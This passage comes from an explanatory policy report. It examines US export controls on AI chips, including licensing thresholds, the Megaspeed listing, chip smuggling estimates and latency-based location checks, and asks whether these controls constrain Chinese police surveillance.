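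This is a stronger position than the Biden administration had planned for small orders. Its framework's Low Processing Performance exception would have let each end user outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than three times as many chips as Alem.Cloud has, and would have been enough for any police system in the table.

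Licensing officers can now ask about surveillance, but the November rule doesn't require them to. They are looking for chips that might end up in China. They would probably look favourably on an application from a well-run Kazakh data centre that keeps Chinese customers out, even if the data centre's main customer was the interior ministry.

### Megaspeed and the smuggled chips

These limits all depend on knowing where chips are and who controls them. The best-known case where American officials have doubted both involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company they suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. The US government put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, so suppliers now need a licence to send it controlled American goods.

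Megaspeed's position shows how different activities can look the same to an exporter who sees only a delivery address in Singapore. Before November 2026 America had no rule on remote access, so a Singapore company broke none by buying chips, keeping them in South-East Asia and renting them to Chinese customers. If the company's ultimate parent was Chinese, however, its supplier had needed a licence since 2023. Moving the chips to China without permission was smuggling.

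Listing Megaspeed also has limited effect on the chips it already has. BIS can punish anyone who supplies it with more, but it cannot seize servers in another country without that government's help. An unlisted subsidiary could keep buying chips while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The new licence requirement for Singapore partly makes up for this, because a subsidiary there would have to apply for a licence to get advanced chips anyway.

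The number of smuggled chips appears to be large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be roughly a million H100s, or fewer of a newer chip. The estimate is the firm's own and covers every kind of buyer.

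One per cent of a million chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. China has 333 prefecture-level districts, so each could have three or four servers able to run R1. Nobody has shown that police obtained restricted chips through smuggling, and AI companies probably took most of them. But even if enforcement stopped 99% of smuggling, which would be a major success against companies training leading models, police could still get all the chips they needed from the remaining 1%.

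### Checking where a chip is

An inspector can visit a data centre and count the servers, but BIS has few inspectors and needs the host government's consent. Some engineers and members of Congress therefore want the chips to report their own location.

The usual proposal relies on the time a signal takes to travel. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and send it back. The signature proves that the answer came from that particular chip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

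maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a computer in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in Urumqi, which is about 5,000 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 50 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. A quick answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. The method gives a maximum distance rather than an exact location, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China.

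The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location check before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it was not allowed to be. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

Location checks could make smuggling to China much riskier for large buyers, because all their chips would fail the check at the same time. The checks would be less useful against police. A secure police network has no connection to the internet, so a chip on it could not respond. Neither could a chip in a law-abiding bank's isolated server room, so BIS would have to either treat a missing response as a sign of smuggling or ignore it. A manufacturer could make chips stop working if they did not check in, but few customers would buy a chip that a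 foreign government could switch off.

Location checks also cannot help when the chip is where it is supposed to be. A server in Dubai or Astana that analyses camera footage for the local police would pass every time. The bill covers only advanced chips, so the T4s and gaming cards that are sufficient for much police work would not need a check.

### What a national computing gap does not measure

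Supporters of chip controls often judge them by how much more computing power the United States has than China. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, has published scenarios in which the American lead in 2027 is either sixfold or twelvefold. That difference matters a great deal to a company trying to train the world's best model, because it determines how many experiments the company can run and how large its next model can be.

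A country's total computing power does not show how much of it goes to police. If China's total were half as large, Chinese AI companies might bear most of the loss, because the government can decide who gets scarce chips first. A public security bureau that needs 50 servers is a small customer with political backing. Chip prices would rise for everyone, but the bureau could afford them more easily than a start-up could.

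Total computing power would matter more if the government wanted to analyse the feeds from all of China's roughly 700 million cameras all day. At 19 streams per T4, that would take about 37 million chips, with the same combined TPP as 2.4 million H100s. This is more than twice the estimated quantity of smuggled chips, so a wider gap might force the government to choose which cameras to analyse, though it already does this. The Urumqi centre could process only a tenth of its feeds at a time, and the police still found it worth having. Newer cameras also detect faces using their own cheap chips, which national totals of computing power leave out.

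The scenarios also leave out efficiency. If developers halve the computing that a model needs to summarise a case file, every police server can summarise twice as many files, but the ratio between the two countries stays the same. A measure of repression would have to track outcomes such as the number of feeds police analyse or the time they take to find someone, and no published series does this.

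### Do controls make China more self-reliant?

Nvidia objects that chip bans help foreign competitors. On this argument, Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. Their programmers learn to use Huawei's software, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch. The United States then loses the sales and any influence it had over the buyers. Some evidence from surveillance supports this. Projects in Xinjiang increasingly called for Chinese hardware after the American listings, and the army's DeepSeek contractor sells machines with Huawei chips.

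Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted to replace American chips anyway. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 even though Washington had allowed its sale. Huawei also lacks manufacturing capacity more than money. Its factories cannot buy ASML's best machines, so it struggles to make enough chips however many customers want them. The November rule makes this harder by giving chip designers in the restricted countries fewer ways to show foreign factories that an advanced design is not a controlled AI chip. On this view, selling more Nvidia chips to China would add to its computing power now without persuading it to stop making its own.

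The reply is convincing for the most advanced models, because training them takes so many chips that a shortage limits developers, but it is less convincing for police. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory and, by common estimates, a TPP of around 12,800, so a server with eight of them could hold R1 and run it at a useful speed. Huawei could supply a few thousand such servers to public security bureaus without matching Nvidia's output. Police can therefore switch to Chinese chips well before China's AI companies can. The older police systems that still depend on Intel processors and Nvidia cards mostly use chips that the controls on advanced chips do not cover.
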